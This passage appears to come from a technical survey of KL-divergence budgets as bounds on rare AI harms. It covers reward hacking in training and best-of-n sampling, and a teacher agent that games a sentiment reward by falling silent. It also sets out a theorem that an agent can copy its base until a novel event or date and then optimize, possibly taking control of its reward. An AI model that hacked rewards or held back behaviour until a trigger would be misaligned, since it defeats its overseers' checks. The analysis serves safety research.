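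In ten Adam runs with a string that was accepted on every problem, the final hack share ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%. At the next higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten. A KL penalty pulled the system back towards the base's proportions, which isn't always an improvement. When each wrong string worked on only one problem, a penalty of β = 0.3 kept the hack share at its base level but reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

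It also mattered which of the checker's mistakes the researchers fixed. At one learning rate, removing a single wrong string that the checker always accepted gave 8 percentage points more true accuracy than removing the same number of scattered errors. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points.

The model was tiny, and the researchers planted the wrong answers themselves. Still, the mechanism suggests that very rare hacks may behave differently from common ones, because the push from other problems is proportional to the model's probability of giving the wrong answer there. An answer with a probability of one in a million would receive almost no push. But this push is only one of the ways training on one problem affects another, and *Wrong the Same Way* finds that the others are about as large.

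### Reward hacking without training

Sampling methods can also over-optimize a proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary best-of-n with two variants. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the proxy score. Best-of-Poisson is best-of-n with a random n, equal to 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. If the proxy score is uniform under the base, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson from the base is within 0.007 nats of that of the exponential tilt with the same average proxy score. Like ordinary best-of-n, best-of-Poisson has a capped density ratio, and the cap equals its average number of draws, μ + 1.

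According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as selection gets stronger. They state this for every bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the bottom half of outputs by proxy score, 1 from there up to the top 1%, 0 from there up to the top 0.01%, and 1 within the top 0.01%. Under best-of-n, the average true reward rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.92 at n = 5, falls to 0.10 at n = 1,000, and rises to almost 1 at n = 100,000. The conclusion does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

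Their hedging method, HedgeTune, uses a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores to solve for the turning point, the strength of selection at which the average true reward stops rising. For soft best-of-n, this is where the covariance between the true reward and the proxy's percentile rank reaches zero, much as in the covariance rule for the optimum. The method needs the true scores only once, and they can come from a stronger but more expensive judge.

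In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 replies to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward in the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved an average true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also tested proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, using 800 prompts with 12,600 replies each. Tuning found the peak in true reward when reward hacking appeared, but when the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, the best choice was not to select.

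Hedging can protect against a harm only if the harm appears in the true scores. Suppose the true reward rises with the proxy score except among the one in a million outputs with the highest proxy scores, which are disastrous. Best-of-n returns one of them 0.1% of the time at n = 1,000 and 63% of the time at n = 1,000,000. A calibration set of 12,600 replies to one prompt has a 98.7% chance of containing none. In that case, the estimated reward would keep rising with n, and HedgeTune would not limit n.

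### Harms too rare to appear in the measurements

Even if a model had given no harmful reply to any of Cho and colleagues' 1,418 prompts, its true harmful rate could still have been as high as 0.2% at 95% confidence. If the base rate were one in a million, that would be a 2,000-fold increase, which can occur with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. Average scores can also miss rare harmful outputs. An output that scores 10 standard deviations below the mean and appears 0.1% of the time lowers the average by just 0.01 standard deviations.

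These experiments can show whether a particular kind of training tends to favour a particular kind of failure, provided the failure is common enough to observe. Moya and colleagues' model almost reached the worst case for a hack that began at 30%. That doesn't imply the same for a one-in-a-million harm, because training can directly reward only the outputs it samples. A run that draws 100,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of drawing a particular one-in-a-million event at least once.

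Training can still make such a harm more likely if it rewards other outputs that rely on the same tendencies. Moya and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had learned to hack rewards then misbehaved more broadly. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own models were too weak to attempt.

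## How does a budget add up over tokens, prompts and repeated use?

So far, we have treated an output as one complete unit, such as a trade or a reply. But a language model writes a reply token by token, an agent takes many actions in one task, and a company may run the same system millions of times. A budget of 1 nat is strict for a system's whole lifetime and very loose for a single token, so we have to specify what the budget covers when we state a guarantee.

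### The chain rule

A model that works step by step gives a sequence a probability equal to the product of its steps' probabilities, each conditional on the history before it. The log-ratio of the whole sequence is therefore the sum of the steps' log-ratios. Averaging under π gives the chain rule:

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(·|h_t) ‖ π0(·|h_t) ) ]

where h_t is the history before step t. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof. The log-ratio of step t depends only on the first t steps, so later steps drop out of its average. Averaging over step t itself leaves the KL divergence between the two next-step distributions. It follows, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, that a cap of δ nats on every token limits a turn of at most L tokens to Lδ nats.

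The histories in the formula come from π. Suppose a system copies the base until it happens to write an unusual phrase, then behaves differently. Someone measuring its per-step divergences on the base's histories might never see the phrase and would report a divergence of almost zero. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared an easily computed estimate, based on a shared set of recorded runs, with the divergence on the agents' own runs. The estimate ranked 28 pairs of models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but was typically 7.5 times too high. It is therefore useful for comparing agents but not for checking a budget.

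An agent's history also contains observations from its environment, such as web pages or error messages. If the probabilities for the next observation depend only on the history and the action, not on which agent is acting, they cancel in the density ratio. The KL divergence of the whole run is then the expected sum of the KL divergences for each of the agent's own actions.

These sums can be large. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied an agent trained on tasks with many turns. Its individual actions were fairly ordinary under the base model, with an average negative log-likelihood of 12.2, compared with 10.3 for the base model's own actions. Yet over successful runs the cumulative log-ratio reached about 228 nats, though this figure is not quite comparable with the per-action ones because it also counts the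 model's written reasoning. Failed runs can reduce the overall divergence by at most 1/e nats, so if a tenth of runs succeeded with that average log-ratio, the divergence would still be above 22 nats, which is enough to make a one-in-a-billion harm certain.

### From outputs to consequences

What happens in the world after a system acts is a possibly random function of its outputs. By the data-processing inequality, the consequences under π and π0 can't differ more in KL divergence than the outputs do. A budget on outputs therefore also limits the probability of a crash or an injury.

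The consequences often differ by much less than the text does, because many texts can encode the same action. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) uses the chain rule to split the divergence between outputs into the divergence between actions and the average divergence between the ways of wording each action. If 0.9 of an agent's 1 nat comes from wording that has no effect on the world, only the other 0.1 nats can contribute to harm. For a one-in-a-million harm, that lowers the bound on its probability from 9.5% to 1.2%.

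All this assumes that the world responds the same way to the same outputs, which can fail when other people know the policy. Suppose a company's system answers ransom demands, and criminals attack only companies that pay more than 1% of the time. The base pays 0.1% of the time, so nobody attacks. The selected system pays 2% of the time, a divergence of only 0.041 nats per demand, and attacks become certain. Attacks had probability zero under the base, so if the assumption held, any finite budget would have ruled them out.

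The guarantee still holds when people react to past outputs. If criminals learn only from payments they have seen, those payments are part of the history, and criminals would have learned the same thing from the same payments under the base. The guarantee fails if they learn about the policy in another way, such as from leaked instructions. Operators can also break it by supervising a new system less because they have heard it is more reliable.

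Performative reinforcement learning studies environments of this kind. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend on the deployed policy. The environment's terms then no longer cancel, and the chain rule gains a term for the change in the environment. A budget on outputs doesn't limit that term. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) prove that stable outcomes exist among several learning agents by assuming a limit on how sensitive the environment is to the agents' policies. A bound on harm would need a similar limit.

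### A task with 1,000 steps

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm under the base. Training changes it by 0.001 nats per step, which could shift typical action probabilities by only 4% or 5%. By the chain rule, the total is 1 nat. The base's chance of any harm during the task is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1000, or about 0.1%. With a budget of 1 nat, the binary KL bound limits the trained agent's chance of harm to 22%.

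At a single step, a cap of 0.001 nats lets the probability of a one-in-a-million harm rise to at most 0.023%. But the agent takes 1,000 steps, and if the cap applies at every step and after every history, the chance of at least one harm is at most 20.2%, slightly below the 22.1% that the total budget allows.

A cap at every step helps far more when the harm requires a long run of unlikely steps. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) measured how improbable passages from 16 novels are under a safe language model and found a median of 3.197 nats per token. A typical 50-token passage therefore has a log-probability of about −160. A total budget of 160 nats, which averages 0.8 nats per token over a 200-token text, would allow a system to reproduce the passage every time, and half that budget would allow it about half the time. If each token must instead stay within 0.8 nats and the system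 can't save unused allowance for later, no token of the passage can have a probability above 46%, so the chance of producing all 50 in a row from a given starting point is about 10^−17.

### Similar actions can lead to different states

The chain rule seems at first to conflict with a finding by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024). *Correlated Proxies* compares two penalties for keeping a system near its base. One penalizes differences between action probabilities in the states the system visits. The other penalizes differences between occupancy measures, which record the share of time a system spends taking each action in each state. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

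Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Its actions are close to the base policy's, but it tends to give slightly less insulin. Repeated over time, this small difference pushes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that for any penalty on action probabilities in a broad family that includes KL, some task has a policy that scores better than the base on the penalized proxy reward and worse on the true reward.

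The proof relies on a small change that accumulates. In a simplified version, a system starts in a good state. At each step, it may move permanently to a bad one, with probability 0.001 under the base policy and 0.002 under the selected policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the share of discounted time in the bad state rises from 50% to 67%, yet the average action divergence is only 0.00013 nats per step.

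The explanation is that Laidlaw and colleagues' measure of action divergence contains a factor of 1 − γ, which turns a total into an average per step. With γ = 0.999, the total is 1,000 times larger, or 0.13 nats. Moulin and Neu (2023), in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming*, prove the general relation:

KL between occupancy measures ≤ (average action KL) / (1 − γ)

To see why, we can stop the run at a random step, choosing step t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. The state and action at that step follow the occupancy measure. By the data processing inequality, their distributions diverge between the two systems by no more than the runs up to that step do. The chain rule gives the divergence between those runs as the discounted sum of the action divergences. In the example, the occupancy measures diverge by 0.057 nats, which is below 0.13. So small action divergences keep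 the visited states similar if their total is also small.

For ordinary text generation, Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two sides are equal, because each state is the whole text so far and has only one possible history. In most other tasks, many histories lead to the same state, and a budget on actions also restricts changes that don't affect where the system ends up. This may help explain their experimental results, which they reported at the best penalty strength they tried for each method. In the diabetes simulator, the base's true reward was −72.6 thousand. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, while one on states and actions together gave −48.9 thousand.

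However, occupancy is a poor measure of brief catastrophes. A harm that lasts one step and happens once in 22% of 1,000-step tasks takes up only 0.022% of the time. Raising its share from one in a million to 0.022% adds less than 0.001 nats to the occupancy divergence. To limit the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, the budget has to cover the whole run.

### What an average over prompts hides

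Training measurements often average over prompts as well as tokens. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the mean divergence per token times the reply length equals the divergence of a whole reply, averaged over prompts. For replies of 1,000 tokens, a mean of 0.00001 nats per token is therefore 0.01 nats per reply on average.

A budget that averages 0.01 nats per prompt allows 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand if the system matches the base model on the rest. On that prompt, a harm with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model can reach a probability of 76%. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, point out that the likelihood of safe replies can also fall sharply on a few prompts while the average hardly changes. Instead of constraining the average, they limit the share of safety examples on which the log-likelihood of the safe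 reply falls by more than a threshold. In their main experiments, it may fall by more than 0.1 nats on at most 5% of examples. The method does not limit how far the log-likelihood falls on those examples.

An average budget still limits the average rate of harm, because KL divergence is jointly convex: mixing several pairs of distributions in the same proportions can't produce a divergence above the average for the pairs. If p_x and q_x are the probabilities of harm on prompt x, then

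kl( E[q_x] ‖ E[p_x] ) ≤ E[ kl(q_x‖p_x) ] ≤ B

where E averages over prompts. The first step is the log-sum inequality again, applied to the harmful and harmless probabilities separately. With an average base rate of one in a million and an average budget of 0.01 nats, the overall rate of harm is at most 0.16%. In the example it is 0.076%, since the dangerous prompt appears only once in a thousand times.

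That limit applies only to the mix of prompts used for the average. If some group of users sends the dangerous prompt one time in ten, their rate of harm is 7.6%, and the rate for an attacker who always sends it is 76%.

A cap on every prompt removes this weakness. He and colleagues require their total budget to hold for every input. With a cap of 0.01 nats per prompt, the probability of harm stays below 0.16% on any prompt where the base model's rate is one in a million, no matter who sends it or how often. But the base rate must also hold for each prompt. An average of one in a million could come entirely from one prompt in a thousand on which the base model does harm 0.1% of the time, and there the same cap allows harm up to 0.82% of the time.

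Agents can also encounter unusual inputs during a task. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) therefore define divergence as the maximum over all possible observations, so a strange email or web page can't give the agent a larger budget. They advise developers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token, partly because of a dialogue experiment with a fixed budget for each episode.

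### One use or many

A per-use budget limits the chance of harm in one use. To limit the chance of at least one harm in N uses, we need the total budget for those uses and the base model's chance of causing any harm in them, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N if p is its chance of harm in one use. If the budget is B nats per use, the total is NB. Designers can also set a lifetime budget, which stays fixed however many uses there are.

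The table shows the largest chance of at least one harm when the base rate is one in a million per use. The third and fourth columns are for a budget of 0.01 nats per use, and the last column is for a budget of 0.01 nats across all uses.

| Uses | Base chance of any harm | Using only the total, NB | Using the cap on every use | Lifetime budget of 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
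| 10 | 0.001% | 1.57% | 1.56% | 0.23% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 15.5% | 14.6% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 79% | 0.82% |

The lifetime budget gives by far the best protection, but over 1,000 uses it leaves an average of only 0.00001 nats per use, which rules out most useful training. A density-ratio cap is less restrictive. For example, best-of-16 sampling makes a one-in-a-million harm at most 16 times as likely in each use, so the chance of that harm occurring at least once in 1,000 uses is at most 1.6%.

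The fourth column and the best-of-16 figure assume that each harm happens within a single use. Some harms build up over several uses that are each harmless, such as extracting a book one page at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) criticizes copyright guarantees that cap the density ratio separately for each prompt, because they give no protection when someone uses many prompts. If each use has a ratio cap of C, a particular combination of outputs from N uses can become up to C^N times as likely.

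When a harm can build up over many replies, as when a book is copied piece by piece, the budget has to cover everything that contributes to it. According to *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, a limit of k nats per token adds up to mkT nats over m replies of T tokens. Separate budgets for each user aren't enough, because users can pool what they have received, so everyone with access has to share one budget for each book.

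Even with a budget of zero, a system is only as safe as its base. A base with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm on each use has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once over a million uses.

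## What if the base distribution is not as safe as assumed?

Every bound so far takes the base harm rate p as known. In practice, designers have to estimate it from samples, or trust that a model trained to imitate careful people has inherited their caution. The table shows what happens when they believe p is one in a million but it is really ten or a thousand times higher.

| True base harm rate | KL budget of 1 nat | KL budget of 0.01 nats | Order-2 Rényi cap of 1 nat | Density-ratio cap of 16 |
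|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million, as assumed | 9.5% | 0.16% | 0.13% | 0.0016% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.8% | 0.23% | 0.42% | 0.016% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22.1% | 0.82% | 4.2% | 1.6% |

If the base distribution's probability of harm, p, is a thousand times higher than assumed, the bound from a 1-nat KL budget rises by a factor of 2.3, because it depends on p only through its logarithm. A ratio cap's bound would grow a thousandfold.

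This matters when designers choose a limit to meet a target. Suppose they want the probability of harm to be at most one in a million and believe the base rate is one in a billion. Either a KL budget of about 6 millionths of a nat or a ratio cap of 1,000 would guarantee that. If the base rate is really one in a million, the KL budget still keeps harm below about 6 in a million, while the ratio cap allows up to 1,000 in a million. The cap permits far more useful training, but if p is underestimated, the harm it allows rises by the same factor.

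### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose designers draw n independent outputs from the base distribution and find no harm. If the true rate of harm were p, this would happen with probability (1−p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper limit, about 3.7/n, because it splits the 5% error between the two sides.

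Ten thousand clean outputs show only that the base model's probability of harm, p, is below about 0.03%, which allows a probability of harm of up to 18% under a 1-nat budget. Three million clean outputs would lower the limit on p to one in a million and the bound on harm to 9.5%. Three billion would lower the bound on harm to 5.9%. Under a ratio cap, by contrast, each tenfold increase in the number of clean outputs cuts the bound by a factor of ten.

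These limits apply only to the mix of prompts in the sample and to harms that someone checking the outputs would recognize. A checker can't count harms that nobody has thought of, so the base rate of those harms remains an assumption.

### Estimating rates too small to count

Importance sampling can estimate lower harm rates by drawing outputs from a model that produces harm more often and correcting for the difference. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make such a model by steering. They collect safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two sets, and add a multiple of it to the activations as the model generates text. Each harmful output is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one, and harmless outputs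 count as zero. By the change-of-measure identity, the average of these weights over all outputs is the original model's harm rate.

The weights vary widely if the two models differ too much, so Angell and colleagues also blend the steered model with the original or switch back to the original after some number of tokens. On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

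The results also show that testing one answer per request can greatly understate the risk. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The harm rate can also depend heavily on wording. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm rate was 0.9 in a million, but for a paraphrase it was 19%. A budget of 1 nat per prompt would allow harm rates of up to about 9% for the first wording and 84% for the second.

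The main danger in importance sampling is missing a kind of harm that steering doesn't make more frequent. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's outputs is harmful, and 90% of the harmful ones are of a kind that the steered model produces no more often than the original. A thousand samples from the steered model have a 91% chance of containing none of that kind, and the estimate will then be about ten times too low. Ordinary sampling can't easily expose such an error when harmful outputs are far rarer than one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs access to the model's weights and that the judge, itself a language model, makes mistakes.

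*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that hold with certainty if the judge is reliable. The method treats the possible replies to a prompt as a tree in which each branch is a next token with a known probability. The algorithm explores branches that are likely and whose internal activations point in a harmful direction. When it finds a harmful partial reply, it adds that reply's probability to a running total and stops exploring there, on the assumption that a harmful beginning makes the whole reply harmful. The total never exceeds the true harm rate, however badly the search is guided.

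In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and used a short list of words to detect harm. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the harm rate was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harm and gave an upper limit of 5.2% on that rate. The true rate could lie anywhere between those two figures.

A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on p, but the search gives only a lower bound, which can prove that a base is too dangerous to use but not that it is safe enough. The same kind of search could produce an upper bound by adding up the probabilities of harmless replies. To show that p is below one in a million, however, it would have to cover more than 99.9999% of the model's output probability, which is infeasible for long texts.

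The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate p without finding any harmful example. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, assuming the features are independent. But if a common cause activates all 20 once in a million cases, the true rate is 10^34 times higher. In the center's experiments up to that point, methods of this type had not beaten importance sampling.

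### Filtering the base with a verifier

Designers can also try to make the base safer. Suppose a verifier approves a set V of outputs, and the system draws from the base until it gets an approved one. Filtering multiplies the probability of each approved output by 1/π0(V), so the new base harm rate is

p_V = π0(H and V) / π0(V)

For any distribution π that produces only approved outputs, the divergence from the original base splits into two parts:

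KL(π‖π0) = −ln π0(V) + KL(π‖filtered base)

This is the conditioning formula from the first section. The first term is the divergence caused by filtering, and only the second measures selection among approved outputs.

If the verifier rejects every harmful output, p_V is zero, and no selected distribution with a finite divergence from the filtered base can cause that harm. This guarantee fails if any harmful outputs pass. Suppose the verifier rejects 99.9% of harmful outputs and 10% of outputs overall. Filtering then reduces the probability of a harm from one in a million to about one in a billion, but under a 1-nat budget from the filtered base, the bound on the selected distribution's probability of harm falls only from 9.5% to 5.9%.

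Filtering outputs through a verifier can make harms outside its specification more likely. The filter multiplies the harm rate by the share of harmful outputs that pass divided by the share of all outputs that pass. Suppose the verifier approves only plans with a checkable proof of some property, and nine in ten plans fail because no proof is found. If plans with an unspecified harm always pass, their rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. A 1-nat budget from the filtered base then allows that harm up to 11.8% of the time.

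This does not mean that filtering has made matters worse at a fixed total divergence. Filtering out nine in ten plans uses 2.3 nats, so a system 1 nat from the filtered base is 3.3 nats from the original one. Without the filter, 3.3 nats would have allowed the same harm up to 28% of the time. The mistake is to give the system a new budget after filtering while still using the old value of p.

The order of the two steps also matters. If designers select a system within a budget of B and then filter its outputs, the result can be up to B/π(V) nats from the filtered base. For example, a system that stays within 1 nat but passes the verifier only half the time can be up to 2 nats away after filtering.

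### A good imitation can be a bad base

Language models usually get their base distribution π0 by imitating text that people wrote. If τ is the trusted policy (how those people behave) and π is the selected distribution, then training limits KL(τ‖π0) and the budget limits KL(π‖π0). But the people's safety record would help bound harm under π only if KL(π‖τ) were small.

As Cohen and colleagues point out, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the first two divergences can be tiny while the third is infinite. Suppose the trusted people never delete a client's backups, and the imitator deletes them one time in a thousand. Then KL(τ‖π0) is about 0.001 nats. If the selected system is identical to the imitator, its divergence from that base is zero, but its divergence from the trusted people is infinite because it sometimes deletes backups and they never do.

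We can use the binary KL to calculate how accurate the imitation would have to be. If people never cause some harm and KL(τ‖π0) is ε, then the data processing inequality limits the imitator's harm rate p to at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is about ε when ε is small. An imitation error of 0.001 nats per complete output guarantees only that p is below 0.1%, and a policy with a 1-nat budget relative to that imitator could still cause harm in up to 22% of outputs. To guarantee a base rate of at most one in a million, the error would have to be no more than about a millionth of a nat for the whole output.

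### Why new situations give an optimizer more room

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that makes the best possible use of its data. The imitator considers every computer program that could have generated people's actions and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs start out more credible. After observing people, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly.

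Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, such as the arrival of a type of message that nobody had ever sent before. Write K(E) for the length of the shortest program that recognizes E. The theorem says that some policy obtains nearly the highest possible expected utility while remaining close to the imitator, if E is simple to describe. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program s in the imitator's mixture and build a modified copy, s′. The copy behaves like s until E happens. From then on, it searches for and follows a policy with expected utility above some target just short of the maximum.
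2. The copy is at most Δ bits longer than s. Those bits describe E, the utility function, a number that tells the search when to stop, and a fixed amount of code for the search itself. The copy's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s.
3. Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions. No observation can have favoured one over the other, so the ratio of their weights is unchanged.
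4. This holds for every program in the mixture. Together, the modified copies have at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. After E, the imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it. The log-ratio is never more than Δ bits, and neither is its average, the KL divergence.

The divergence is at most 0.69Δ nats over the rest of the agent's life, however long that is. (The theorem as printed gives a limit about twice as high.) If Δ were 200 bits, an illustrative figure since Δ depends on the programming language, a budget of about 139 nats would be enough to follow the high-utility policy. An agent allowed 0.001 nats per step would have 1,000 nats over a million steps. Even a total budget of 1.4 nats would let an agent follow the high-utility policy with a probability of 1%, by the convexity of KL divergence.

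The trusted people's behaviour does not appear in the bound. Even if they would never act this way after E, the imitator has no evidence about that, so it can't rule out a simple explanation on which they would. Testing before E doesn't help, because even a million clean outputs would fit the modified programs as well as the originals. So p can jump when E happens without any earlier sign.

As training data grows, the simplest event that has never occurred becomes more complex, but very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular date can be such an event, since some very large numbers have very short descriptions. An agent could copy the imitator until that date, which uses none of its KL budget, and then start optimizing.

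The claim that the high-utility policy is harmful is a premise separate from the theorem. To support it, Cohen and colleagues cite arguments that near-maximal pursuit of an imperfect reward tends to be dangerous, for instance because an agent could secure its reward by taking control of it. The theorem is no cause for worry if the reward is safe to maximize. But a KL budget is mainly useful when the reward isn't safe, and in that case the budget may fail exactly when circumstances are new.

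They prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected utility, even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. They therefore don't conclude that another distance would be better than KL divergence.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the teacher's base. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a small sentiment model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the researchers built the agent to limit its divergence over the whole conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

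With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the sentiment model scored its empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once both sides had fallen silent, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of its budget on the same change but succeeded only partly.

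The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred the less optimized teacher:

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base over 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base over 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat over 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total budget left the share of empty replies about the same at 10 nats and raised it at 20 nats. The behaviour was at least as far from normal even though the average divergence per token had fallen.

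Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent diverged more from people than from the model. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make an event with a probability of one in 22,000 certain, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent like this. The argument is strongest if the agent almost always behaves this way. If it did so in only half of its conversations, the rate among people would have to be below one in two billion for the divergence to exceed 10 nats.

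The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an optimizer can find a simple pattern to which the base gives a low but not negligible probability, and then continue it with little additional KL divergence. However, silence is simple regardless of its reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. Budgets of 10 and 20 nats are also large enough to change behaviour drastically even with a perfect base. Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

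### An imitator that never exceeds the trusted policy

Their remedy is a different kind of imitator, described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of the most credible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

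Suppose one credible model of the demonstrator gives three actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.60, 0.40 and 0. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, which gives 0.60, 0.29 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 11% of the time. It never takes the third action on its own, because one credible model gives that action zero probability.

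The guarantee for KL budgets has a one-line proof. If the true policy τ is among the credible models, the imitator's probability for each action is at most τ's. Replacing the imitator by τ in the log-ratio can therefore only make it smaller, so

KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖pessimistic imitator)

Any system within budget of the imitator is also within budget of the trusted policy, and it cannot take an action that the trusted policy never takes. A parameter α determines how credible a model must be to stay in the set. If α is below δ times the true policy's prior weight, the true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

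This restores the bounds of the earlier sections but doesn't improve on them.

The pessimistic imitator also has drawbacks. The optimizer must be able to decline to act, because in the example with three actions, any system that always acts has a divergence of at least −ln(0.89), or 0.12 nats. A thousand such steps would use about 117 nats. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of requesting help have a finite sum, so requests become rare. But the probability could still fall like t^(−0.34), which would mean about 14,000 requests in the first million steps.

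An imitator did better than that in a toy simulation, where it chose restaurant features for a travel agency's three fussy clients. It started with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The true policy was one of the models it considered, which designers of a real system couldn't assume.

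Nobody has a tractable version for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the credible set. Where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant explanation of the data. They also concede that staying close to human behaviour limits how far a system can surpass it, and that their negative result concerns an idealized learner.

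### Later work

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the imitator's weakness as a safeguard. The agent models its environment with the same kind of mixture over programs and receives rewards between 0 and 1, but it considers rewards as low as −L possible. Just as the imitator can't rule out that people would behave differently after a new event, this agent can't rule out that a new event will bring a reward of −L forever. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

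They prove, without using a KL budget, that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for some constant C, the optimizing part of the agent is never the first to cause E. But L must grow exponentially with K(E), the complexity of the event. If K(E)+C is 100 bits, L must be about 10^30, and their limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L. An agent with a guarantee against complicated catastrophes might therefore seldom act on its own. The agent is also not computable, it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and it might build a successor without the safeguard.

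*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that people can run today. Consensus sampling combines k models, at least s of which are safe, and doesn't require knowing which ones. In each round, it draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes that output's probability under each of the k models. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer.

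In any round, the chance of returning a given output is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, which can't exceed its average probability under the safe models. Over R rounds, the probability of harm is therefore at most R times the average harm rate of the safest s models. This bound is proportional to p, as it is with a density-ratio cap, and it holds even if the other models are malicious.

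The method often gives no answer when the safe models seldom produce the same outputs, as may be the case for long texts from independently trained models. Kalai and colleagues tested it with two ordinary image sources and one that hid a card number in its pictures. For 30 prompts, it never returned a picture with a hidden number. It gave no answer 37% of the time with one round and always answered with four rounds. The test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same model and so agreed perfectly. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying models that are unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the decision.

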